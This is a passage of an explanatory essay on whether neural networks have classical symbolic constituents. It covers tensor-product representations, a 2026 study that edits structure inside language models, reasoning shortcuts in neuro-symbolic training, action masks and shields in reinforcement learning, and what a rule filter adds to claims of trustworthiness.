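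The roles preserve the order. Adding the vectors for the square and the triangle without roles gives (3, 5) whichever shape is on top. Using (1, 1) as the role vector for both positions gives (3, 3, 5, 5) in either order. A network with either representation would encode which shapes were present but not how they were arranged.

The scheme bears on systematicity because a network that can represent a square above a triangle by binding and adding already has the four vectors it needs to represent a triangle above a square. With one new vector for a circle, it can also represent the circle above or below either of the other shapes.

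Fodor and McLaughlin had complained that a connectionist could as easily wire a network to pair aRb with something irrelevant. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that this is true of "connectionist architecture" only because people use the term for almost anything non-classical with many units working in parallel, whereas an architecture that forms tensor products of its fillers and roles has to support systematicity. This reply covers networks built to compute tensor products. If a network developed such vectors through ordinary training, we would still want to know why training produced them.

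### Whether the parts are really there

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1990/1991) argue against Smolensky that a network cannot explain systematicity if its processes do not respond to the constituents of its representations, and merely implements a classical system if they do. Smolensky hoped to avoid both outcomes, but Fodor and McLaughlin argue that his representations lack constituents in the required sense.

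Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, on which one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce a physical instance of it. For example, nobody can write "John loves the girl" without writing "John". But the vector (3, 1, 5, −3) contains neither a 2 nor a 4, so the vectors for the square and the triangle do not occur in it. On Fodor and McLaughlin's view, absent parts cannot cause anything, and no process can be sensitive to them, so such a vector can at most represent a structure without having one.

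They also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. The vector (3, 1, 5, −3) is the sum of a bound square and a bound triangle, but it is also the sum of (3, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −3), and of infinitely many other pairs. The vector alone gives no reason to prefer the pair that represents the shapes.

Smolensky replied that his critics had overlooked how distributed representations work. The constituents are present as overlapping patterns of activity, and a network can extract them by unbinding, which needs only the weighted sums that networks already compute. Guarini adds that classical machines also depend on their wiring to decompose representations. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" rules out cutting it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine cuts it correctly because its builders wired it to treat spaces as boundaries, just as a tensor product network's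 wiring lets it find the right components.

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher on the connectionist side, distinguished more generally between concatenative and functional schemes for representing complex expressions. In a concatenative scheme, such as written English, the complex expression contains its parts. In a functional scheme, such as tensor products, the whole need not contain its parts, but reliable procedures can build it from them and recover them from it. Van Gelder concluded that connectionists could have compositional representations while rejecting the language of thought, Fodor's theory that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head.

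Aydede disagrees with both sides. The two conditions that define a classical architecture do not specify how the machine stores the parts of a complex representation. A network that met both conditions with functional representations would therefore have a language of thought, though perhaps a "new and potentially very exciting" kind. He also points out that Fodor and McLaughlin assume without argument that only explicitly present parts can be causes, when this is an empirical question.

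By the mid-1990s the exchange had reached a standstill. *On being systematically connectionist* noted in 1994 that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. In *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, McLaughlin (1997) was still writing a partial answer to a sixty-seven-page reply from Smolensky. Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "classical", which more evidence could not settle. The factual question was whether a trained network's behaviour depends on classical constituents, and the networks of the time were too weak to test this on anything like language. Smolensky had written in 1990 that the learning rules and simulators of the day did not seem powerful enough.

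### Replacing the network's vectors with an equation

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) reports a direct test on networks that were not designed to use tensor products. Smolensky, who invented the theory being tested, is one of the paper's four authors.

The method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow on a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector, and its decoder writes the answer from that vector. The researchers trained ten copies, all of which got every test list right.

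1. They guessed the roles. A letter's role might be its position counted from the left, its position counted from the right, or both together.
2. They trained a second and much simpler model, which gives each letter and each role a vector, binds and adds them as in the example of the shapes, and passes the sum through one fixed linear transformation. Training adjusted these vectors and the transformation until the result came as close as possible to the encoder's vector.
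3. They discarded the encoder's vector, gave the decoder the equation's vector in its place, and counted how often the decoder still wrote the whole list correctly.

With positions counted from both ends, the decoder was at least 99.98 per cent accurate in every copy. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense because the network starts its answer with the last letter. Giving all the letters the same role also failed.

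An equation this simple could easily have failed to fit. If the roles are positions from the left, for instance, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, has to equal the vector for V M Z, and a network's vectors need not satisfy that. A larger number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the good fits either, because a scheme in which a letter's role is the pair of letters on either side of it has 729 roles, against 21 for positions counted from both ends, and it fitted worse. The researchers also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant, and the equation with a single role for every letter fitted those networks well.

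They repeated the test on four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. When they counted positions from both ends, average accuracy was above 99 per cent for eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3 per cent for the other.

Language models are harder to study because they produce a vector for every token at every layer, with no single vector for a sentence. For seven models with public weights (Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1), McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, on the theory that information about the sentence collects there. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, even when the researchers replaced the model's vector with one computed by an equation using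 the roles subject, verb and object. For sentences of varied construction, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar.

A separately trained decoder can show that a model's vectors contain information without showing that the model uses it, so the main experiment used the language model itself instead. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence, such as putting it in the passive. In each of the model's 25 layers, they replaced the vectors for the words of the problem with vectors from the equation, leaving the vectors for the fixed instructions unchanged. The model then wrote its answer as usual.

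The replacement hardly changed GPT-OSS's accuracy. On its own, the model scored 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the other four tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic. These results come from a version of the equation that assumes each word's vector holds that word and all the words before it, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object". Versions in which each vector held only its own word did worse.

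The equation relies on a parsing program, which the researchers wrote for each task, to identify the subject and object, whereas GPT-OSS had to identify them itself. The experiment therefore shows that the model's vectors contain something very like a parse, but not how the model arrives at it. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks actually compute tensor products. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

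### Moving "clever" to another noun

To show that the individual parts matter, one has to change one part and leave the rest alone. Replacing everything at once does not show this. In the example of the shapes, suppose we want to replace the square on top with a circle, whose vector is (3, 0). We subtract the bound square, (2, 2, 1, 1), from (3, 1, 5, −3) and add the bound circle, (3, 3, 0, 0), which gives (4, 2, 4, −4). Unbinding the top now gives (3, 0), the circle, and unbinding the bottom still gives (1, 4), the triangle.

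McCoy and colleagues did the same to trained networks, using the vectors they had found with DISCOVER. In their opening example, "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtract the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object. The model then behaves as though its input were "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Other edits change a filler. In −2 + 3 × −4, turning the 3 into an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time.

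Across 31 types of edit to GPT-OSS, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0 per cent of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8 per cent and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2 per cent. Moving a relative clause is demanding because the model must change the form of the clause's verb when the clause moves from a plural noun to a singular one.

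These results bear on the objection that absent parts cannot be causes. "Clever" as an adjective of the subject has no particular location in the vector, since each edit changes every number. Yet removing it and adding it back in another role has the same effect that moving a constituent would have. If a cause is something one can alter to alter the outcome, then "clever" bound to its role is a cause. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the whole vector is the cause, and that "clever plus the rest" is only one of infinitely many ways to divide it.

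The experiments partly answer that as well. Edits that respected the sentence's grammar succeeded far more often than edits that respected only its word order, so only some ways of dividing the vector predict what the model will do. The justification for dividing "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces is about the same.

The edits also revealed a difference from the classical machine, where "A" has its own place on the tape inside "A&B". Editing only the vectors at a word's own position was nearly enough to change the word's identity, but it worked much less well for changing the word's role. This is because in GPT-OSS the vectors of other words also carry information about the structure.

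### Combinations hidden from the analysis

A sceptic could still say that the network has one unstructured vector for "cats as subject" and another, unrelated one for "cats as object". The sum of such vectors would encode order without containing a symbol for cats, much as the node labelled "A&B" contains no "A".

To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when fitting the equation, such as the letter C in third place or the word "scientist" as a subject. They then tried the equation on examples that contained those pairs. If the network's pairs were unrelated units, the equation could correctly place only the letters whose pairs had been included, and the rest would be placed by guesswork. With three pairs left out, there are six ways to put three letters into three gaps, so the equation would be right at most one time in six.

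The equation did much better than that for almost every network, including all seven language models. The exceptions were one type of letter network and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. As a check, the researchers ran the test on networks whose inner workings they knew. The equation extended to hidden pairs when the network combined fillers with roles, and failed when it did not.

This result comes closest to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because the same "scientist" appears in both positions. But the researchers hid the pairs only from the equation. The networks had already been trained on them. The test shows that a network's representations of familiar combinations are systematic, but not that the network can handle new ones.

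McCoy and colleagues point out that a network can have compositional representations and still fail on cases missing from its training. In an earlier study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. To explain how this could happen, McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, a 2013 system that stores one vector per word. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen", so the table of vectors is compositional to some degree. But because it is still a table, it would have no sensible vector for "queen" if the training text had left that word out.

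### The network that failed on repetition

The doubts about Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, which translates invented words into coloured discs, concern its behaviour. The network is a small transformer, the type behind most language models. Each puzzle uses a miniature language with four words for colours and three that act as instructions, such as "repeat the colour before this word three times". The input is one long string containing a few translated examples and the string to translate. One colour word appears in the examples only by itself, so using it with an instruction requires a new combination. The weights stay fixed across puzzles.

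One failure in the re-test by Goodale and Mascarenhas shows how arbitrary the network's gaps are. The network failed on a string that differs only in its colour words from one it had translated correctly in Lake and Baroni's test. It gave the intended translation for 46 per cent of the pairings of words with colours, or 64 per cent when the examples were shuffled. Its accuracy also depended on which colour was held out, although the rules treat all colours alike. With the examples in their original order, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the held-out colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow.

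The network had a sharper limit when learning rules for repetition. In training, every instruction had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn new instructions to repeat a disc between two and eight times, with more mistakes as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which only means leaving the disc as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new versions without any instructions of length four, those versions could not reliably repeat a disc four times. Woydt and colleagues found a related error in one of the original puzzles, where the network got 41 per cent of the answers right and tended to treat the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

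None of this directly contradicts McCoy and colleagues. Goodale and Mascarenhas studied one small network trained on a single kind of puzzle, while McCoy and colleagues studied networks that had mastered their tasks, since their method measures how much of a network's success survives the replacement. Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the network itself on new strings and new rules, whereas McCoy and colleagues tested the equation that described the network on new combinations. As the word2vec example shows, the same network could do well on one test and badly on the other.

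The broader conclusions conflict. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with generic architectures neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, while McCoy and colleagues conjecture that standard networks naturally converge on tensor products. Both claims go beyond their evidence. Neither paper reports an experiment that would connect them, which is to fit the DISCOVER equation to Lake and Baroni's network and compare the 51 strings in the re-test that it always translates with the 25 that it never does. If the equation fits only the vectors for the successes, the failures come from missing structure, but if it fits both sets, the structure is there and the later layers use it incorrectly.

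Woydt and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could have compositional abilities, so a counterexample would have to be a way of training networks that reliably produces such abilities, not just a single network that has them. Tensor products turned up in four kinds of letter network and seven language models, which is some evidence that training tends to produce them, though McCoy and colleagues leave the question of how the structure arises during training for later work.

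### Symbols as a description of the problem

Even if a network behaves like a symbol system, the symbols may belong only to our description of its task. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues defend this view in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). Two of the five authors, Lake and McCoy, did the work in the last few sections.

They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. A computational explanation describes the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like, while an algorithmic explanation describes the representations and steps the system uses to get there. Marr used the example of a bird, where the principles of lift explain why it can fly, and feathers and muscles explain how.

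Griffiths and colleagues argue that logic and grammar belong to the computational level. The old evidence that human minds use symbols came from behaviour, especially people's ability to combine ideas and produce new ones, and networks now behave in similar ways. By one count, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. People are also less orderly than the classical picture suggests. Like language models, they let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is valid. But the networks learned their behaviour from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems. So symbols help explain what the networks learned to approximate, but the mechanism may not be symbolic.

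On this view, a filter's specification describes the problem in Marr's sense. The rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once holds for correct answers, whatever system produces them. A network that always obeyed the rule might contain it, or might simply have learnt from millions of images in which no light was both red and green.

A problem with the proposal is that if a network is systematic only because its training data were, a lookup table filled in from the same data would fit the account equally well. Griffiths and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence is no longer enough to settle the question. They say that support for symbols at the algorithmic level now needs new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks might produce their behaviour by implementing symbolic systems.

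Experiments on GPT-OSS a year later provided this kind of evidence. McCoy and colleagues now say that symbols matter in such models' internal processing as well as in their training.

### What it would take to show implementation

By Guarini's definition, a lower-level account of a system implements a higher-level one only if the higher-level account is itself a complete, precise and algorithmic description of how the system changes. A Pascal program meets this standard because one can work out each step it takes from the program and its input, without knowing anything about the chips it runs on.

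Applied to a network, this sets a series of hurdles, and the work on GPT-OSS clears some of them.

| To show that a network implements a classical system | What McCoy and colleagues found | What remains open |
|--|--|--|
| Its representations have parts that one can find and change | Edits to parts worked 90.3 per cent of the time | Why about one edit in ten failed |
| The same part serves in every role | The equation extended to pairs hidden from it | Whether the network copes with pairs that are new to it |
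| Its processes are steps that operate on those parts | Answers changed as they should after most edits | What the steps are, and how the later layers carry them out |
| The symbolic account leaves nothing out | Replacing the vectors cost at most 2.36 per cent of accuracy on six tasks | Tasks that no simple program can solve, such as most ordinary use of language |

The hurdle about steps matters most for calling a network classical, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition concerns processes. Edits show that the processes respond to structure. To show that they are classical, researchers would have to write down the symbolic steps, for example "find the verb, find its subject, check whether the subject is plural", then find each one in the network and show that interfering with it breaks only that step.

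McCoy and colleagues think that the full standard will not be met. They favour limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 position that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only ever realise them approximately. They cite the failed edits, but those could also mean that the researchers guessed the roles slightly wrong. The decoder that reconstructed sentences from full stops provides better evidence. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it got 71 per cent of the complicated sentences exactly right from the model's own vectors and 96 per cent from the equation's imitations of them, although it had trained only on the originals. The most likely explanation is that the model's vectors hold a blurred version of the structure and the equation holds a clean one.

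An approximate symbol system may differ from an exact one in important ways. In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues describe a 1990s attempt to build ACT-R, a well-known symbolic theory of the mind, out of standard network parts. The builders had to drop some of its most powerful features, including memory items that could contain whole lists and rules that could match patterns of any complexity. O'Reilly and colleagues think that people are only partly systematic too, and that these limits are a clue to how the brain produces systematic thought.

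It is probably wrong, or at least too simple, to call a language model that fills in a form behind a token mask "subsymbolic inside", since GPT-OSS had structured vectors even without a mask. But McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with known structure, and their method needs open weights, so the finding may not carry over unchanged to other tasks or to larger models.

The same method would provide a test for the networks that label driving videos. A researcher could treat "pedestrian" and "cyclist" as fillers for the role of agent and "crossing" as a filler for the role of action, and fit an equation to the network's vectors with some combinations left out. The researcher could then subtract the vector for a pedestrian as agent, add the one for a cyclist, and check whether the network outputs a cyclist crossing. Success would be good evidence of constituents, but failure would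 be weaker evidence against them, because the researcher might have picked the wrong roles, as with the list-reversing network when positions were counted from the left.

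## Checking whether the filter has changed the network

The structure that McCoy and colleagues found in language models arose without a filter. A filter could still help create structure inside a network, but that depends first on whether engineers added it before or after training.

A filter added after training, such as the repair that Ledaguenel and colleagues describe, changes no weights. The network therefore has the same constituents as before, and there is no change to test for.

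A filter used during training can change weights in every layer, because the error signal passes back through the rules. The network may not absorb the rules, though, because the filter can correct its mistakes and leave it with less to learn. Take the network that gave "square above triangle" 0.02 and "triangle above square" 0.3 for a picture with the triangle on top. Without a filter, the training signal on the second label's raw score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With an exactly-one layer, the final output is already 0.95, so the signal shrinks to about 0.05. A network could bring its error close to zero by pushing the first score towards 0 while the second stays at 0.3, and its raw outputs would then never indicate a triangle above a square.

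### Taking the filter away

To find out which of these happened, one has to remove the filter and measure what remains.

1. Train two networks from the same starting weights on the same examples, one with the filter and one without.
2. Remove the filter and compare the raw outputs of both networks on new inputs. Count how often each breaks the rules and how often each is right.
3. Look at the internal concepts. If a unit has the name "pedestrian", check whether it responds to pedestrians.

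The second network is necessary because the first might have learnt to obey the rules from the examples alone. The third step is necessary because a network can do perfectly on the second step and still have the wrong concepts.

Checking a network's concepts usually requires people to label them, which is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the problem, describes a partial substitute. Engineers train several networks until they all answer accurately, then compare their concepts. If the concepts differ, at least one network has learned the wrong ones. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the networks may all have made the same mistake.

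### Two digits and a rule with a symmetry

The survey calls this mistake a reasoning shortcut. The system gives accurate answers that obey the rules, but its concepts are wrong. The smallest example uses two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. A network reads each image, and a fixed rule then determines from the two readings whether the digits differ. The only feedback in training is whether the final answer was right.

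This system is a solver rather than a filter, because the network alone does not output whether the digits differ. But the training signal still passes through a rule, so the example is relevant to any filter that shapes a network during training.

Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| Images | Differ? | Sum | Swapped reading | Differ? | Sum |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 and 0 | No | 0 | 1 and 1 | No | 2 |
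| 0 and 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 and 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 and 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | No | 2 | 0 and 0 | No | 0 |

The swapped network gets every answer right but misreads every digit. More data would not help, because the four rows cover every possible case. Let a be the network's reading of a 0 and b its reading of a 1. The target "differ" requires only that a and b be different, so a = 0, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 0 both have zero error. The random starting weights determine which one training reaches.

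With the sum as a second target, a pair of 0s must give a + a = 0, so a = 0. A pair of 1s must give b + b = 2, so b = 1. The swapped reading gives 2 for a pair of 0s, so training will push the network away from it. The sum could replace the first target, because two digits differ exactly when their sum is 1.

This argument depends on the same reader handling both images. If the network looks at both images together, it can give any pair of readings for any pair of images. When the target is "differ", each of the four rows then has two acceptable readings, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to get every answer right, 15 of them shortcuts. When the target is the sum, the first and last rows have only one acceptable reading each, but the two middle rows can still be read in either order. That leaves four ways, three of them shortcuts. The sum rules out every shortcut only because the engineers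 built one reader and used it twice.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout doesn't affect whether two digits differ, but it changes a sum of 0 to a sum of 2.

Some shortcuts lose information as well as mixing up names. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 9 is odd. A network can label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 and still get every answer right. Anyone who discovered the swap in the swapped network could repair it by exchanging the two names, but no renaming can repair this one, because it gives 2 and 4 the same label. This matters for constituents because the swapped network still has a distinct symbol for each digit, while this one has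 only two symbols for all ten.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how often networks take shortcuts in practice. They tested three ways of training with rules. DeepProbLog derives the answer from the network's concepts with a layer of probabilistic logic. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The semantic loss applies the rules only as a training penalty.

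In the first experiment, training covered every possible combination of concepts. For each method and task, the researchers collected 30 networks with nearly perfect answers. On a task about whether three bits add up to an odd number, every network had taken a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, 96.7 per cent of the networks trained with DeepProbLog had taken one, compared with 82.9 per cent for the semantic loss and 100 per cent for Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the networks read each bit or digit separately, none took a shortcut with any of the three methods on either task.

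Reading each digit separately was not enough when the data had gaps. In MNIST-EvenOdd, training covered only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight all even and eight all odd. Because 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12, a network can swap even digits for odd ones and still get the training sums right. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100.

| Method | Sums | Digits | Digits with the best remedy tried |
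|--|--|--|--|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 96.2 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.6 |

The semantic loss comes closest to a removal test because it uses the rules only during training. An ordinary neural layer gives the final answer, so the scores measure the network alone. The network had learnt to produce correct sums from digits that were almost all wrong.

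The best remedies all combined several measures. DeepProbLog needed labels for some of the digits, a penalty for favouring a few digits over the rest, and a requirement that the network be able to reconstruct the image from the digits it had read. Digit labels alone left DeepProbLog's score at 0.1 and raised the semantic loss method's score to only 21.5.

Networks read the digits better when trained on sums and products together than on either alone. On a small set of digit pairs, networks trained only on sums scored zero on the digits under all three methods. Those trained only on products scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those trained on both scored at least 98.3. The two-digit argument applies here at a larger scale, since a wrong reading that preserves the sums will usually give wrong products.

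The task is harder with real images, such as the scenes filmed from cars in BDD-OIA. This dataset has labels for 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and four actions, such as stopping. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels to its training raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Shortcuts do not fully explain the low concept scores, because a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3.

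If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network can use the shortcut of labeling pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop. This becomes dangerous if the network is reused in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could then drive into a pedestrian.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling needed to prevent shortcuts. Its network classifies an image by how close its internal vector lies to those of a few labelled examples. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, such examples prevent shortcuts on sums of digits and on two sets of logic tasks with pictures, Kandinsky and Clevr. In the driving scenes, neither these examples nor full concept labels have removed all shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), Takemura and Inoue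 put the rules and constraints into a single matrix and found that the way engineers connect rules to a network strongly affects how well the network avoids shortcuts.

### Networks without their masks and shields

Few experiments remove the rules and then measure the network by itself. The path-finding comparison by Ahmed and colleagues does, because a semantic loss is a penalty applied only during training, and the network trained with it obeyed the rule slightly more often. For constraint layers, the rectangles experiment by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz suggests that the network did not learn the rule, since its raw score never came to cover the whole of the broader class.

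Most of the other evidence comes from agents. An action mask is a shield that gives forbidden actions a probability of zero before the agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gave a theoretical justification for training agents this way. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) looked at what the mask does to the network.

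Their main environment was Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One action, "descend", works only when the player stands on a downward staircase and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. An agent without a mask tries to descend in the wrong places and learns to stop. Because it uses the same weights in every situation, it also becomes less likely to descend in the right places, before it has ever reached one. The probability of descending where it was possible started at 1/43, or about 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The agent needed over 100 million frames to recover.

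The mask did change the network, because it kept the probability of descending on staircases high. But the network never learnt where descending was impossible. During the first 200 million frames, it gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where the action could not work, and only the mask stopped the agent from choosing it. The researchers also compared the network's internal activations in states where an action was possible with those in states where it was not. The correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0, so the network hardly distinguished the two.

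Zabounidis and colleagues successfully taught the network the rule directly, by adding an output that predicted which actions were possible and training it on the correct answers. The correlation fell to about 0.4, and the predictions were 99 per cent accurate. A network with this output but no mask was just as accurate, so the mask had not helped the network learn the rule.

The paper's most dramatic result is less useful because it reflects a bad filter as well as the network behind it. Masked agents scored 45.6 with the true masks and −0.9 without them, but in the second case their masks came from a prediction output that had not been trained for them.

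The Snake experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* was a more direct test, because the trained agents each played 1,000 games with no shield. Those trained with a shield did worse than the one trained without, even when they had lost 100 points for every blocked action during training. This may be because the penalties were for actions that might lead to a crash later, while the unshielded agent learnt from actual crashes.

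Alshiekh and colleagues consider it an advantage that an agent needs no information about its shield, but this also helps explain why the agent learns so little from one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent will be too reliant on its shield if engineers switch it off suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent begins to experience the results of its own bad choices while it can still learn from them.

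### What rules in training can instil

Training a network with rules can teach it something that remains after the rules are removed. The modest gain on paths is one example, and the semantic loss also made a digit classifier far more accurate when most of its images had no labels. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues also report theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, any network that fits the answers perfectly must have the intended concepts if the task has no shortcuts.

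A second theorem covers imperfect networks. It applies when the same network reads all k images and repeating one digit k times never gives the same answer as repeating another. The sum of two bits meets the second condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are different. A test of whether two bits differ does not, because both pairs give "no". When both conditions hold, the share of misread digits is at most proportional to the k-th root of the share of wrong answers. With two images and 1 per cent of answers wrong, that root is 10 per cent, so the theorem guarantees rather less accuracy for the concepts than for the answers.

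*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) offers a way to measure how well a network has learnt a set of rules. It treats the network as assigning a truth value to each basic statement and measures the distance between those values and the ones the rules require. If training with rules reduces that distance on new inputs, we can fairly say the network has learnt the rules.

That sense of learning a rule is weaker than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Their tape machine and their machine of labelled nodes assign the same truth values to "A and B" and to "A", so both would be equally close to the rules of logic, though only the tape machine has constituents. Accurate concepts don't establish that a network has constituents either, since it could identify both "square above triangle" and "triangle above square" correctly with two unrelated detectors.

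A digit network that reads each image separately treats a 0 in first place exactly as it treats a 0 in second place. The classical account predicts this kind of reuse, but here the engineers built it in before training began. When the networks could read both images together, training through the rules seldom produced even the correct digits.

Learning the wrong concepts isn't evidence that a network lacks constituents either. The swapped network has the same internal organisation as the correct one, and if a researcher replaced its vector for one digit with its vector for the other, its answers would change as they should. The researcher would find the mistake only by comparing the network's concepts with the images.

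To find out whether training through a constraint layer gives a network constituents, researchers would have to train the two matched networks, remove the layer and apply the methods of McCoy and colleagues to both. If moving a part from one role to another changed the answer correctly only in the network trained through the layer, the layer would be responsible. If it worked in both, ordinary training would have been enough. None of the experiments on shortcuts, masks or shields made this comparison. The results on masks suggest that a network learns a rule poorly when a filter enforces it on the network's behalf, and that a penalty or direct training on the rule is more likely to teach it.

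## Working out which claims of trustworthiness follow

A company that sells a driving system with a symbolic filter may call it trustworthy, and a buyer could take that to cover at least five claims. The table shows what the filter adds to each claim, and what classical cognition would add if the system had it.

| Claim | What a filter adds | What classical cognition would add |
|--|--|--|
| The outputs obey the written rules | A guarantee, if the filter's software works | Nothing by itself, since a classical system may accept other rules |
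| The outputs are correct | Fewer errors, among those that break a rule | Valid steps, which give true conclusions only from true premises |
| The stated reasons are the real ones | A record of the filter's own changes | Explicit steps that a report could copy |
| The system will behave well where no rule applies | Nothing | The ability to think about new cases, without good judgement about them |
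| The system understands | Nothing | Perhaps one ingredient |

### Obeying the rules and being right

Engineers add a filter to secure the first claim, and it works however badly the network was trained. Classical cognition offers no such guarantee. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions concern how a mind builds and processes its representations, and they leave open which rules it accepts, so a driver whose thoughts have constituent structure can still decide to run a red light.

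Claims about correctness are harder to establish. Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 120 break a rule and 80 do not. The rules are true, so no right answer breaks one. The filter changes all 120 rule-breaking answers, turning 70 into right answers and 50 into other wrong ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|--|--|--|
| Right | 800 | 870 |
| Wrong and breaks a rule | 120 | 0 |
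| Wrong but obeys the rules | 80 | 130 |

No violations remain, but 130 answers are still wrong. A developer can truthfully report that violations fell from 12 per cent to zero, even though errors fell only from 20 to 13 per cent.

The filter also removes a warning sign. Before filtering, anyone could test an answer against the rules, and 800 of the 880 answers that passed, or 91 per cent, were right. After filtering, every answer passes and 87 per cent are right. The 880 answers that the filter left alone are as reliable as before, but only 58 per cent of the 120 it changed are right. A developer can preserve the warning by marking the changed answers. The system could instead reject them and ask a person, which would leave 80 errors in 880 answers, but this wouldn't work for urgent decisions such as those a car makes at a junction.

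In practice, the gap between how many outputs are valid and how many are correct can be much wider than in this invented example, as it was for the constraint layer that ranked sushi.

Classical cognition would help with correctness in a different way. A valid inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so a system that reasons validly adds no errors, but it doesn't remove the errors it starts with. For example, a self-driving car might follow the rule that it goes forward if the light is green and the road is clear. If its network reads the light and the road correctly 95 per cent of the time each, and the mistakes are independent, it gets both premises right about 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent, the system still reasons validly but may send the car into the path of a lorry.

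### When a shield misreads its situation

Guarantees that come with a mathematical proof also depend on perception. The shield on the water tank forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, and the proof that the tank never overflows assumes that the shield receives the correct water level. If a sensor shows 92 litres when the tank holds 97, the shield will let the agent open the valve, and the tank may overflow even though the shield has applied its rules correctly.

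Small error rates add up over many steps. If a shield misreads its situation in 1 per cent of steps, and each step is independent of the others, the chance of 100 correct readings in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one misreading is therefore about 63 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent over 100 steps, the shield could misread only about one step in 10,000.

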